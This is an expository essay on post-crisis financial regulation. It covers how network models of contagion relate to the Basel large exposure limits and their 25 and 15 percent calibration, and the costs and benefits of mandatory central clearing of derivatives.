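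Several other reasons for the rules owe little or nothing to network models. One was opacity. The G20 leaders paired clearing with a requirement to report derivatives to central databases, so that supervisors could see who held what. In Chicago, Haldane himself called lack of information the unifying theme of the crisis. In his Amsterdam speech, he said that an investor in one of the most elaborate mortgage products would have to read over a billion pages to understand it. The figures in his table give about 3.8 million, because he multiplied by the length of a prospectus once too often, but that is still more than any investor would read.

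AIG was another reason, because most of its contracts required no collateral until trouble started. The Obama administration's reform plan of June 2009 blamed AIG's excessive risk-taking and banks' poor management of the risk that their counterparties would fail. Clearing houses had collected margin against that risk for generations.

The most prominent official reason for the rules on the largest banks was moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Creditors who expect a government to rescue a bank have less reason to care how it behaves, so the bank can borrow cheaply and run with less capital. The Dodd-Frank Act's full title lists ending "too big to fail" and ending bailouts among its purposes. At Pittsburgh, the G20 leaders said they wanted to reduce moral hazard, and that standards for important institutions should reflect the cost of their failure.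 The Basel Committee's G-SIB framework also cited moral hazard, along with the harm a bank's failure does to others, which the bank has no incentive to consider.

Rules against concentrated lending existed well before 2009. American law had restricted what a national bank could lend to one borrower since the 1860s, and British banks already had to report each exposure above 10 percent of their capital before Lehman failed. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia used those reports to map the links between British banks in 2008.

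### Did the models cause, shape or only support the rules?

There is little sign that network reasoning caused the move to central clearing. Regulators were promoting clearing before Haldane's speech, it had worked for Lehman's interest rate swaps, and the usual arguments for it were about margin and transparency. In the Chicago speech, Haldane said that clearing houses encourage simpler contracts, can be held by regulators to the standards of a public utility, and shorten the chain of debts. Only the last of these benefits depends on the shape of the network. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia wrote that their model "speaks to the rationale" for the drive toward central clearing, which the G20 had already begun. They also said that it could justify some parameters of the international liquidity standards, which regulators had just agreed on.

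Surcharges are a harder case, because governments had spent so much on rescues that some extra requirement for the largest banks was likely whatever the modellers did. The Basel Committee could have chosen the banks by total assets, the easiest of several methods, but it made ties to other institutions one of five categories in its score. The 2013 version of its framework explains this by "the network of contractual obligations in which these firms operate". Network reasoning probably shaped the rule, though Bernanke's kind of reasoning would have been enough for the Committee to include the category.

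Its influence seems strongest on mapping, the least famous of the three proposals. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress created the Office of Financial Research to collect data across the financial system, and Gai, Haldane and Kapadia expected it to help trace the network. Haldane had said in 2009 that the links mattered as much as the institutions, and supervisors had to start gathering data on those links before anyone could calibrate a model. Regulators went ahead with the other rules without waiting for the data.

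The content of the rules also suggests that regulators were not following the models closely. If they had been, they would have noticed that a dense network can be safest for small shocks and most dangerous for large ones, and would have had to say which kind they had in mind. They would probably also have tried to stop banks from becoming alike, since Haldane gave uniformity as much weight as complexity. None of the three rules does this. Clearing houses create the kind of hub that is dangerous in the models, and Haldane warned in *On counterparty risk* in 2012 that without good risk management they might become "a new, more virulent, strain of the systemic virus". By then he was describing the G20's commitment as a rewiring of the network, but the G20 had already made that commitment.

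Private influence is still possible. Haldane was a senior official as well as an author, and he sat on international policy committees, so he could have made these arguments in meetings that left no public record. At most, the documents show that network models gave officials a common vocabulary and an additional argument for measures they mostly already favoured, and affected some details of the surcharge and data collection.

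### Warnings at the time, and a complaint that came later

Some scientists thought the models could not support even this much. In the issue of *Nature* that carried Haldane and May's paper, the physicist Neil Johnson wrote that researchers should validate any toy model statistically before suggesting policies based on it. He asked who would fly in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747, according to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* (2011). The economist Thomas Lux, also in that issue, thought it essential to use what was known about network structure.

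Faia (2011), in *Comments on "Complexity, Concentration and Contagion", by Gai, Haldane and Kapadia*, pointed out that the simulated banks follow fixed rules and do not choose their positions. That exposes the model to the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can wrongly predict the effects of a new rule. Andrew Lo was more favourable in his comment on the same paper. Lo (2011), in *Complexity, concentration and contagion*, called "complex adaptive system" a hackneyed phrase but thought Gai, Haldane and Kapadia had given it a concrete meaning that was relevant to the reform debate.

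Johnson's objection is strongest against using a model to set a number. It is weaker against the claim that a well-connected bank can do more harm than an isolated one, which gives a direction rather than an amount and fits what happened in 2008. The biological comparisons add little to that claim. They are weakest in describing how banks respond, since hoarding cash, unlike quarantine, harms others, as Haldane acknowledged.

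Enriques and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. About a decade after the crisis, they found that most financial rules were still "atomistic", meaning that they judge each institution on its own, and called regulators' use of network theory patchy. They count the surcharge as an exception and mandatory clearing as a deliberate change to the network's structure. But even the surcharge uses only totals. Two banks that each owe $50 billion to other financial firms get the same score on the indicator for such debts, even if one owes it to hundreds of small lenders and the other to a few banks at the centre of the system.

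Some researchers would like regulators to use measures such as DebtRank, which estimates how much of a network's economic value one institution's default could affect. Only regulators have the data to calculate it reliably, and small errors in data about contracts can produce large errors in estimates of systemic risk. A total that a bank can report and a supervisor can check is a cruder measure but less prone to large errors.

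Enriques and colleagues make the same criticism of large exposure limits, which change the network without considering any firm's position in it. They suggest lowering the limit as the counterparty becomes more central. The Basel Committee applies a rough version of this in a single step, capping exposures between G-SIBs at 15 percent and all others at 25 percent.

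## Limits on large exposures and how 25 and 15 percent were chosen

Most of the Basel standard that sets the 25 percent limit on exposures to one counterparty covers how to add up those exposures and which borrowers to treat as one. The Basel Committee published the standard in April 2014 to replace guidance from 1991, under which countries had measured exposures, and even capital, in different ways.

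### What a bank has to count

A bank with $10 billion of Tier 1 capital can have at most $2.5 billion at stake with any one company. That total includes the bank's loans to the company, its holdings of the company's bonds and shares (even those it holds only to trade), its exposure on derivatives and at least 10 percent of any undrawn credit line. In 2013 the Committee had proposed counting most credit lines in full, because a company close to failure will draw whatever it can.

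The company's credit quality and the amount the bank would expect to recover in a bankruptcy make no difference, and banks can't use their own risk models. The Basel Committee explained in 2013 that the rule was a simple backstop against the largest possible loss, so it did not want errors in banks' models to affect it.

Securities that a borrower has pledged as collateral reduce the exposure, but the bank must then count an exposure to whoever issued them. Mortgaged property does not reduce the exposure to the borrower. Protection against default works like pledged securities, shifting the exposure to the seller. If the bank lends $2 billion to another financial firm and buys protection on half of it from an insurer, it counts a $1 billion exposure to each. A bank that bought much of its protection from one seller, as several did from AIG, would see that dependence in its totals. However,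 for positions held for trading, if either the seller or the borrower is not a financial firm, the bank counts only its exposure on the protection contract, which is usually much smaller.

A bank that invests in a fund must look through it to the assets inside, unless its stake in each asset is below 0.25 percent of the bank's Tier 1 capital, or $25 million for a bank with $10 billion of Tier 1 capital. If it can't identify the assets, it must assign the investment to an imaginary counterparty called the "unknown client". The 25 percent limit applies to the total of these investments, so a bank can't avoid the limit by buying funds whose assets it can't identify.

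### Which borrowers count as one

When a bank gets into trouble, several of its largest borrowers often turn out to have really been a single borrower, according to the Basel Committee's *Measuring and Controlling Large Credit Exposures* (1991). Some customers try hard to hide such links.

The Basel Committee now requires banks to treat counterparties as one if one of them controls the others. Holding more than 50 percent of the voting rights automatically counts as control. Banks must also group counterparties if financial trouble at one would probably cause trouble at the rest. A bank must check for this kind of dependence whenever its exposure to one counterparty passes 5 percent of Tier 1 capital. Examples include a landlord that gets half its income from one tenant, or two borrowers that get most of their funding from the same source and could not replace it. The bank can still count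 them separately if it shows its supervisor that the dependent firm could find other customers or lenders in time.

This is the closest the standard comes to network analysis, because a bank must also consider whom its counterparties depend on. Elsewhere it looks mostly at the counterparties themselves.

### Exemptions and breaches

The exemption for governments also covers their central banks. The Committee left the risk of lending to governments for a separate review. Loans between banks that last less than a day are exempt too, because a limit could disrupt payments.

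The most contestable exemption is for exposures to approved clearing houses that arise from clearing. In 2013 the Committee noted that a clearing house can fail, and that a limit would protect its members and encourage them to spread their trades among several clearing houses. It also noted that governments had just told banks to clear their standard derivatives, and that a strict limit might reduce the margin clearing houses collected or split the market into smaller, riskier pieces. The Committee exempted these exposures in 2014 and said it would review the decision by 2016. The exemption was still in the standard in August 2026, though banks must report such exposures once they reach 10 percent of Tier 1 capital.

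A bank that breaches a limit must tell its supervisor at once and correct the breach quickly. The Committee rejected a softer limit that banks could exceed with permission, but it left penalties to national supervisors. In a crisis, supervisors may have to accept breaches of the limit on lending to other banks after they happen, to keep the interbank market stable. The limit therefore helps mainly by keeping exposures small before a crisis starts.

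### How many failures a bank can survive

A bank would use up its Tier 1 capital if it lost the full value of four exposures at the 25 percent limit. At the 15 percent limit between G-SIBs, it would take seven, since six would use up only 90 percent. But a bank is in serious trouble well before its capital reaches zero. The table shows a bank with $10 billion of Tier 1 capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, ignoring the small fall in risk-weighted assets as loans are written off.

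| Counterparties that repay nothing | Tier 1 ratio if each was at the 25% limit | Tier 1 ratio if each was at the 15% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 4% |
| 5 | | 2.5% |
| 6 | | 1% |
| 7 | | Capital gone |

The minimum Tier 1 ratio in the United States is 6 percent. This bank would fall below it after two failures at the 25 percent limit or three at the 15 percent limit.

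The Committee says the limit is meant to keep one sudden failure from endangering a bank's survival. If survival means staying above a ratio of 6 percent, a 25 percent limit achieves this for any bank that starts at 8 percent or more. But a 40 percent limit would also achieve it for the bank in the table, so the aim doesn't explain why the Committee chose 25 percent.

The Committee also sets no cap on the sum of a bank's large exposures. A G-SIB could therefore have exposures of 15 percent of its capital to each of the other 28 G-SIBs, or 4.2 times its capital in total. In 1991 the Committee noted that the European Commission had recommended capping the sum at eight times capital.

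### Where 25 percent came from

The 25 percent figure came from a survey of existing practice. In 1991 national limits mostly ranged from 10 to 40 percent of total capital, a broader measure than Tier 1. The Committee thought that a limit below 10 percent was unrealistic because of the loans many banks already had, and that one above 25 percent would loosen the rules in most countries. It therefore recommended 25 percent as an upper limit, without using a model of losses.

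The 1991 recommendation covered lending to private borrowers other than banks, and the Committee expected looser limits on short-term lending to banks. The 25 percent limit now used to reduce contagion between most banks was therefore chosen for loans to non-bank borrowers.

By 2013 many countries had a limit of 25 percent of total capital, while others had limits between 10 and 50 percent or used a different measure of capital. The Committee wrote that its recent analysis suggested there was room to tighten the limit, but it did not set out that analysis. It kept the limit at 25 percent but proposed measuring it against CET1 or Tier 1 capital, since only those absorb losses while a bank keeps operating. For the largest American banks in 2015, Tier 1 was about 82 percent of the broader measure used in US law, so the change was equivalent to cutting the old limit to about 20.5 percent.

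The information available in 2013, which the Committee called incomplete, suggested that only a few exposures were above the new limit. The Committee planned a further impact study before settling the number. The April 2014 announcement confirmed a limit of 25 percent of Tier 1 capital but gave no calculation to support it.

In the United States, Congress had already written 25 percent into the Dodd-Frank Act and allowed the Federal Reserve to set a lower limit. An older rule lets national banks lend up to 15 percent of their capital to one borrower, plus another 10 percent if easily sold securities fully back the extra amount. US and European regulators thus kept a familiar number but applied it to a stricter definition of capital. Long use shows that banks can operate under a limit of about this size, but not that 25 percent is better than 20.

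### Where 15 percent came from

In December 2011, the Federal Reserve proposed a 10 percent limit on exposures between firms with more than $500 billion in assets. The limit was a share of the broader measure of capital, so it equaled roughly 12 percent of Tier 1. Several commenters asked what the 10 percent was based on.

The Basel Committee's own proposal, in March 2013, was a limit of 10 to 15 percent on exposures between G-SIBs. It said that losses at one G-SIB could make investors fear that others held similar assets or had lent heavily to the failing bank. A limit on exposures directly addresses only the second fear. The Committee argued that a failure would do more damage if it spread to another G-SIB than to a smaller bank, which is a good reason for a lower limit but doesn't help choose between 10 and 15. In April 2014 it chose 15, the loosest limit in its range, again with no calculation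 in the announcement.

Two years later, the Federal Reserve published a staff paper that supported 15 percent with a credit risk model. The paper accompanied *Single Counterparty Credit Limits for Large Banking Organizations* (2016), a new proposal for the American rule. The Federal Reserve is a member of the Basel Committee, so its staff may have done some of this work earlier, but the 15 percent limit was published before the model.

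The calibration started from the idea that lending to another systemically important firm is riskier than lending the same amount to an ordinary company. Such firms do similar business, share counterparties and get funding from the same places, so whatever ruins the borrower is likely to hurt the lender too. The staff found in the data that defaults of systemically important firms were more closely correlated with one another than with defaults of other companies. They put these correlations into the model and looked for the limit at which a loan to another systemically important firm carried no more credit risk than a loan of 25 percent of capital to an ordinary company. The result was consistent with a limit of 15 percent.

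Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that when the lender is already in trouble, an ordinary borrower has a 3 percent chance of defaulting and another G-SIB has a 5 percent chance. A loan of 25 to the ordinary borrower then has an expected loss of 0.75, the same as a loan of 15 to the G-SIB. If the G-SIB's chance of default were 4 percent, the matching loan would be 18.75, and at 6 percent it would be 12.5. Small changes in the estimated chance of default therefore change the limit considerably. That chance is hard to estimate because very few G-SIBs have ever defaulted, so there is little direct evidence on how often they default together.

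The 15 percent limit also depends on the 25 percent limit it was derived from. If Congress had chosen 20 percent, the same calculation would give 12 percent. The model estimates how much tighter one limit should be than the other, but it assumes the general limit is correct.

The staff did not account for how much more harm the failure of two systemically important firms would do than the failure of one such firm and an ordinary company. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that this pointed to a limit below 15 percent. In its final rule, it said it had considered a lower limit but decided against it because large banks need to do business with one another. It did not quantify either the extra harm or the cost to business, so the choice of 15 percent rests on judgement.

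### The dispute over the model

Banks criticized the calibration. Francisco Covas (2016), in *TCH Publishes Research Note on the Methodology Used to Calibrate the Single-Counterparty*, a summary of work for the trade association The Clearing House, said that half of the model's parameters had no empirical basis. Covas also argued that the 15 percent limit was inconsistent with the same banks' capital surcharges, and that to reconcile them the Federal Reserve would have to raise the limit substantially or cut the surcharges roughly in half for most American G-SIBs. Either change would have benefited the association's members. But regulators did choose the limit and the surcharges separately, so the two could imply different estimates of how dangerous a G-SIB's failure is.

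In *Comments in Response to the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2016), the Clearing House and other industry groups asked the Federal Reserve to drop the 15 percent limit unless it had a "compelling analytical basis". They wanted the calculation to account for other reforms that had made G-SIBs less likely to fail and their failure less damaging.

The Federal Reserve (2018) replied that such limits assume the counterparty has defaulted, however unlikely that is, and that the 25 percent limit makes no allowance for a borrower's strength either. This is a good defence of a fixed limit, but it is harder to reconcile with using a credit risk model to choose the number. The argument and the model can still be compatible, because the staff's case rested on how closely the two firms' troubles were linked, not on how likely the borrower was to fail.

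Other commenters thought the limits were too loose. One pointed out that a bank's exposures to four borrowers could equal all of its capital. Another suggested a 5 percent limit on exposures between the largest firms. At 5 percent, it would take twenty total losses to exhaust a bank's capital, but the Federal Reserve kept the limit between those firms at 15 percent.

### The American rule and its likely effect

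The final rule took effect in October 2018. It covers American G-SIBs and other bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets, a threshold that Congress had raised from $50 billion earlier that year. Each company's exposure to a single counterparty may not exceed 25 percent of its Tier 1 capital. The limit is 15 percent for an American G-SIB's exposure to another G-SIB or to a non-bank financial company supervised by the Federal Reserve. A large foreign bank can comply for its combined American operations by certifying that it meets a similar limit at home. The European Union has applied the 25 and 15 percent limits since June 2021, through its Capital Requirements Regulation.

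The Federal Reserve accepted several industry requests. It simplified the test for which companies belong to the same group, and banks must combine their exposures to a customer and its related companies only when exposure to the customer exceeds 5 percent of Tier 1 capital. It also let banks measure exposures on derivatives and securities lending by any method their capital rules allow, including their own models in some cases. Two banks with the same trades could therefore report different exposures under the American rule. The Basel Committee had ruled out models to keep the backstop simple.

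In *Proposed rules to implement single-counterparty credit limits in section 165(e)*, circulated by Tarullo (2016), staff estimated that American banks' exposures above the proposed limits totaled less than $100 billion. Nearly all of that was between the largest firms, so it was the 15 percent limit that would change banks' behavior. For most other borrowers, the 25 percent limit would mainly prevent future concentrations. The staff expected banks to remove most of the excess by cancelling offsetting derivatives, collecting more collateral, spreading their business among more counterparties and clearing more trades centrally.

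### What the limits leave out

A bank can obey every limit and still fail because its borrowers all depend on the same thing. If it lends 5 percent of its capital to each of thirty property developers, a collapse in property prices could ruin it even though no exposure is large. In 1991 the Committee warned that several large borrowers could fail at once for similar reasons. It set no fixed limits on this kind of concentration because, it said, sectors are hard to define and some banks have to specialise by location or by law. In 2013 it listed concentration by sector, region and source of funding among the risks it was leaving for later.

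That is a fair defence of a simple rule, and the rules on connected borrowers catch the closest dependencies. The 15 percent limit also partly accounts for common risks, which were the Federal Reserve's main reason for it. But it applies to each pair of banks separately, and a shock to all the G-SIBs would hit all 28 of a bank's exposures to the others at once. Neither limit stops a run by short-term lenders, who can leave a bank that has no large exposures. To estimate a limit's effect on a whole system, researchers have to simulate it on real exposures, as some did with Mexican banks. The Federal Reserve's calibration compared the risk of loans to two kinds of borrower and did not follow losses through a network.

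The other main worry was that tighter limits would push business to less regulated firms. Commenters raised it against the 10 percent limit proposed in 2011, and also warned of less lending and thinner markets. The staff's estimate of the excess partly eases the worry about business moving, because banks would not have to cut much. The Committee also designed the rules on funds and unknown clients partly to help supervisors watch less regulated firms. Those rules cover a bank's potential losses to a fund, but not lending between funds. They also do not cap the total one fund can borrow from many banks. The investment firm Archegos built up its positions by borrowing from many banks before it collapsed in 2021.

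The rule caps banks' claims on one another at 15 or 25 percent but does not cap their claims on a clearing house. Banks that follow the staff's suggestion and clear more trades centrally therefore move some of their exposures outside the limits.

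## Mandatory central clearing of derivatives

Governments deliberately increased banks' claims on clearing houses. Most of the clearing rules that G20 leaders promised in 2009 took effect between 2012 and 2015. *Unintended Consequences of Regulating Central Clearing* (D'Erasmo, Erol and Ordoñez, 2025) describes the American version, in which banks must clear certain classes of interest rate swaps and credit default swaps. They may choose whether to clear others, such as currency and equity swaps, but regulators require more capital and collateral for uncleared derivatives.

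The models at least agreed that smaller exposures between banks are safer. Economists could not agree on whether clearing makes exposures smaller.

### How a cleared trade works

Suppose Dealer A and Dealer B agree to a ten-year interest rate swap on $100 million, in which A pays a fixed rate and B pays the market rate. Both are members of the same clearing house and send it the trade. The clearing house cancels their contract and replaces it with two contracts on the same terms, one with A and one with B, a step called novation. When interest rates move, the clearing house gains on one contract what it loses on the other, so it loses money only if a member stops paying. Firms that are not members can clear trades through a member.

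If A later makes the opposite swap with Dealer C, both of A's trades are with the clearing house and cancel out. Without clearing, A would depend on both B and C for the next ten years.

Every day the clearing house revalues the contracts, collects variation margin from members whose contracts have lost value and pays it to those whose contracts have gained. If market rates rise and the swap becomes worth $500,000 more to A, B pays $500,000 to the clearing house, which passes it to A. This keeps unpaid losses from building up for years, as they could under AIG's contracts.

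Initial margin covers the losses the clearing house could suffer if B fails and prices move against it during the several days it needs to find someone to take over B's side. *Central Clearing and Collateral Demand*, by Duffie, Scheicher and Vuillemey, models the initial margin on credit default swaps mainly as the worst loss a portfolio would have suffered over any five days in the previous 1,000 trading days. Using ten days instead of five increased the margin that dealers had to post by about 25 percent and the margin their customers had to post by about 20 percent. American regulators and the industry disagreed about the right number of days.

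### When a member defaults

If B fails, the clearing house still owes the other members everything due under their contracts. It usually hedges B's portfolio and auctions it to the surviving members, as LCH.Clearnet did with Lehman's swaps. If the bidders want to be paid to take the portfolio, the clearing house covers the loss from several pools of money in a fixed order. The amounts below are invented and in millions of dollars.

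| Layer, in order of use | Available | Used if the loss is 1,000 | Used if the loss is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's initial margin | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| B's contribution to the default fund | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The clearing house's own capital | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Other members' contributions to the default fund | 600 | 200 | 600 |
| Further calls on the other members | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The clearing house's own money is used before the other members' money to give it a reason to set margins carefully, though the amount is usually small. With the smaller loss, the surviving members lose a total of $200 million, even if none of them ever traded with B. With the larger loss, they lose $1,200 million, half of which they must raise at short notice during a crisis. The default fund spreads a rare loss thinly across the members, but it also exposes each of them to the failure of any other.

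If losses exceed the last layer of default resources, a clearing house can usually cut the variation margin it owes to members whose contracts have gained value, or cancel contracts altogether. If that also fails, a public authority has to step in.

### When clearing makes exposures smaller

Suppose dealer A owes dealer B $10 million on credit default swaps, B owes dealer C $10 million and C owes A $10 million. Their exposures total $30 million. If all three clear these contracts, each owes the clearing house exactly what the clearing house owes it, and the exposures disappear. This is multilateral netting, and it makes the case for clearing look obvious in a simple example like this one.

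Now suppose there are two dealers and two kinds of contract. A owes B $10 million on credit default swaps, and B owes A $10 million on interest rate swaps. Under the usual agreement between dealers, the two debts cancel out, so neither dealer is exposed to the other. If they clear only the credit default swaps, B has a $10 million claim on the clearing house and A has a $10 million claim on B. The dealers' total exposure rises from zero to $20 million.

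The network of debts in one type of contract favours central clearing, but the full set of contracts between two dealers can favour leaving them uncleared. Real dealers have many counterparties and many types of contract, so both effects matter. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2011) works out which is larger.

In their simplest case there are N dealers and K classes of derivatives, all equally large and risky. What one dealer will owe another in each class is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and the classes move independently. Adding up K independent positions gives a standard deviation of σ√K, which is less than K times σ because some of them offset each other. A dealer loses money on a failed counterparty only if that counterparty owes it something on balance. For a normal distribution with an average of zero,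 the expected amount owed is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 40 percent of it. With N − 1 counterparties and no clearing, a dealer's total expected exposure is therefore

(N − 1) × σ√K / √(2π)

If the dealers clear one class, each pair still nets the other K − 1 classes. In the cleared class, a dealer's positions with all N − 1 others merge into one position with the clearing house. The total becomes

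(N − 1) × σ√(K − 1) / √(2π) + σ√(N − 1) / √(2π)

The second total is smaller than the first if √K + √(K − 1) is less than √(N − 1). Moving √K to the right-hand side, squaring and simplifying gives

K < N² / (4(N − 1))

For 12 dealers, the right-hand side is 144 divided by 44, or about 3.3. Clearing one class therefore helps if the dealers trade two or three classes and hurts if they trade four or more. As a rule of thumb, it helps when the number of classes is below about a quarter of the number of dealers.

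The same formulas give the figures below for 12 dealers. The unit is a dealer's expected exposure to one counterparty in one class.

| Classes traded | No clearing | One class cleared | Every class cleared, each at its own clearing house | Every class cleared at one clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
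| 6 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 19.9 | 8.1 |

Clearing one class of derivatives out of six increases exposures by only about 4 percent, so the well-known finding that clearing a single class can increase exposures describes a small effect. Exposures depend more on how much dealers clear and how many clearing houses they use. Duffie and Zhu proved that splitting classes between clearing houses always increases exposures compared with clearing the same classes at one.

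The authors had presented a draft in mid-February 2009, seven months before the G20 leaders made their commitment, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2009). Officials probably knew the result, since later researchers described the paper as widely circulated among regulators. Duffie also pointed out that most of AIG's credit default swaps were not standard contracts, so no clearing house would have accepted them. He expected clearing to add little transparency, because most information about default swaps stays confidential even after clearing.

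### Other assumptions, other answers

Assuming equal, independent classes simplifies the algebra, but real markets are different. *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives* (Cont and Kokholm, 2013) starts with a version of the model that uses the actual size of each class. In June 2010, credit default swaps made up under 7 percent of dealers' gross credit exposure on derivatives, and interest rate contracts made up 71 percent. Removing credit default swaps from each pair's netting agreement therefore hardly reduces two dealers' exposure to each other. A clearing house for these swaps would need hundreds of members before multilateral netting made up for the lost bilateral netting. That number depends heavily on two assumptions.

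| Risk of credit default swaps, per dollar of credit exposure | Correlation between classes | Members needed before clearing reduces exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Same as other derivatives | 0 | 461 |
| Three times as high | 0 | 54 |
| Three times as high | 0.1 | 17 |
| Twice as high | 0.2 | 11 |

If credit default swaps are riskier, they account for more of what two dealers could lose to each other, so moving them to a clearing house reduces that exposure more. If different classes of derivatives tend to gain and lose value together, they offset each other less, so dealers give up less offsetting when one class is cleared separately. With 38 members, the number in LCH.Clearnet's interest rate swap service at the time, a clearing house for credit default swaps looks pointless under the first set of assumptions but useful if either of these conditions holds.

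Cont and Kokholm then used the reported positions of the ten largest American dealers and added ten European dealers with identical positions. They estimated from price data that credit default swaps were about two and a half times as risky per dollar of notional value as interest rate swaps. Clearing most interest rate swaps reduced total expected exposure by 26 percent, while clearing only credit default swaps raised it by 2 percent. Clearing both reduced it by 36 percent with two clearing houses and by 44 percent with one. These results were more favorable to regulators, who were asking dealers to clear both.

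Clearing reduced extreme exposures less than average ones. With two clearing houses, JPMorgan Chase's expected exposure fell by 35 percent, but the level it would exceed only one time in a hundred fell by 8 percent. The second figure should matter more to a regulator worried about cascades. The researchers knew each dealer's total positions but not who had traded with whom, so they assumed that each dealer spread its trades in proportion to the others' size. They also treated a claim on a clearing house as no safer than a claim on a dealer, which probably understates the benefit of clearing.

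The effect of central clearing also depends on the shape of the network. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends Duffie and Zhu's analysis to more general networks and to the variability of exposures as well as their average. With few dealers and many classes of derivatives, clearing one class raises both. In some intermediate cases it raises the average but reduces the variability, so whether clearing is better depends on which matters more to the regulator.

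Duffie and colleagues used a real network instead of an assumed one. Their data covered bilateral positions in credit default swaps on 184 governments and financial firms at the end of 2011, or 31.5 percent of the global market in swaps on single borrowers. Fourteen dealers did most of the business. The contracts had a total notional value of $4.9 trillion but only $375 billion after netting each trader's positions on each borrower, so multilateral netting could cancel a great deal.

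One study estimated how much collateral the market would need, rather than the size of its exposures. Moving every contract between dealers to a clearing house raised the total by 28.2 percent if dealers did not post initial margin to each other on uncleared trades, as was common before the reforms. The same move lowered the total by 24.4 percent if dealers already had to post nearly full initial margin to each other. That margin requirement, a separate reform, had itself raised the demand for collateral by 69.7 percent in the study's main case. Clearing therefore reduced the demand for collateral only relative to a market in which another new rule had already increased it.

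The saving also depended on there being few clearing houses, and it went mostly to traders with large, varied portfolios. More collateral has a benefit, since it protects whoever holds it. These results show that the effect of the clearing mandate depended on the margin rules, the number of clearing houses and how dealers reused the collateral they received, so it could not be calculated in isolation.

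### How banks reshaped the network

In all of these calculations, the researchers set what the dealers would clear. D'Erasmo and colleagues instead modeled banks that choose what to clear, and studied what happens when some clear more than others.

Their model adds a cost of failure to Eisenberg and Noe's payment equation and focuses on self-fulfilling collapses. Suppose three banks sit in a circle. Each has outside assets worth 4 and owes 3 to depositors and other outside creditors. Each also owes 3 to the next bank and 1 to the previous one, which nets to 2 owed to the next. If every bank pays, each has 6 to meet debts of 5. But if each expects to receive nothing from the others, it has only 4 to meet those debts, so it fails, and the cost of liquidating it leaves nothing for the next bank, as that bank expected.

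In this example, such a collapse is possible whenever each bank's outside assets are worth less than 5. If the banks clear all their debts, it becomes impossible. If they clear only the larger debts, the threshold drops to 4, because only the small debts are left. But if they clear only the smaller debts, each bank owes the next one the full 3 and the threshold rises to 6, so the system is more fragile than it was with no clearing.

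Something similar can happen between large banks and small ones. If A owes D 3 and D owes A 2, D stands to lose 1 if A defaults. If they clear the debt of 2 but not the debt of 3, D stands to lose 3 if A defaults and must still pay 2 to the clearing house. D'Erasmo and colleagues call this decoupled clearing. In their model, it makes a collapse among the large banks spread further.

The researchers found signs of this pattern in confidential reports that the largest American banks submit to the Federal Reserve. The six biggest banks cleared about the same share of their derivatives throughout the years after the reforms, while smaller banks cleared a growing share. The researchers suggest that the lower capital charge for cleared trades meant less to the largest banks because they often had more capital than they needed. These banks also trade more unusual contracts, which clearing houses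 may refuse, and they may want to keep their positions private. There were 15 closed loops of exposure among the six at the end of 2015 and 6 four years later. The researchers concluded that a self-fulfilling collapse had become less likely to start among the largest banks but could do more damage if it did.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. A growing share of cleared trades at small banks fits decoupled clearing, but it does not show whether those banks cleared the debts in one direction and left the opposite ones uncleared. The researchers inferred the costs of clearing from banks' behavior rather than measuring them. Their main measure of exposure also ignores collateral, which dealers now post on many uncleared trades and which would limit losses. The evidence does support the simpler point that the total amount cleared, the figure regulators usually report,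 can rise while the most dangerous connections remain.

### Risk in a few hubs

The main objection to mandatory clearing is that it concentrates risk in a few institutions that no government could allow to fail. *Central Clearing Valuation Adjustment* (2015) lists "too big to fail" clearing houses among the drawbacks, along with the cash that members need for margin. Eight months before the G20 commitment, Pirrong warned in *The Economics of Clearing in Derivatives Markets* (2009) that a clearing house can increase systemic risk in some circumstances. A regulator cannot avoid the problem by dividing the business among many clearing houses, because that gives up the netting that justified clearing. Cont and Kokholm found that exposures were smallest with a single clearing house, but thought it would also concentrate the most risk. They wrote that weighing these effects would take a model that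 could measure systemic risk, which they did not have.

A clearing house also makes all its members depend on the same calculation of margin, the collateral they must post. Before central clearing, dealers made their own estimates of how much collateral to ask for, and some were wrong. If a clearing house sets margin too low, it does so for every member at once. The largest banks also belong to several clearing houses, so one bank's failure would hit several of them on the same day. Later researchers have simulated this possibility.

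The objection also concerns cash, because clearing largely replaces the risk that a counterparty won't pay with the need to find money immediately. Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of ten-year bonds and uses cleared swaps to cancel their interest rate risk. If rates fall by one percentage point, the bonds gain roughly $80 million and the swaps lose roughly $80 million. The fund is no poorer, but it owes the clearing house $80 million in cash, usually by the next day. If markets are turbulent, the clearing house may also raise its initial margin that week. Funds in the same position might all sell bonds to raise the money, which is the fire-sale channel again. Dealers have to hold idle cash for such calls. Duffie and colleagues estimated that this cash and margin payments in transit together accounted for about 17 percent of all the collateral the market needed before the reforms.

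Defenders of clearing accept that it moves risk, but think a clearing house can manage it better than dealers did. Its contracts offset each other, so it has no large bets of its own. It sees each member's whole position in the products it clears, whereas a dealer sees only its own trades with that member. If a member fails, its margin covers losses first, and international principles agreed in 2012 require initial margin to cover at least 99 percent of expected price moves over the time needed to close out a position. The largest clearing houses must also hold enough to withstand the failure of their two biggest members in extreme conditions. They must write recovery plans in case that is not enough, and they have dedicated supervisors. Cont and Kokholm add that rescuing a clearing house creates less moral hazard than rescuing a bank, presumably because the clearing house has not been making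 such bets.

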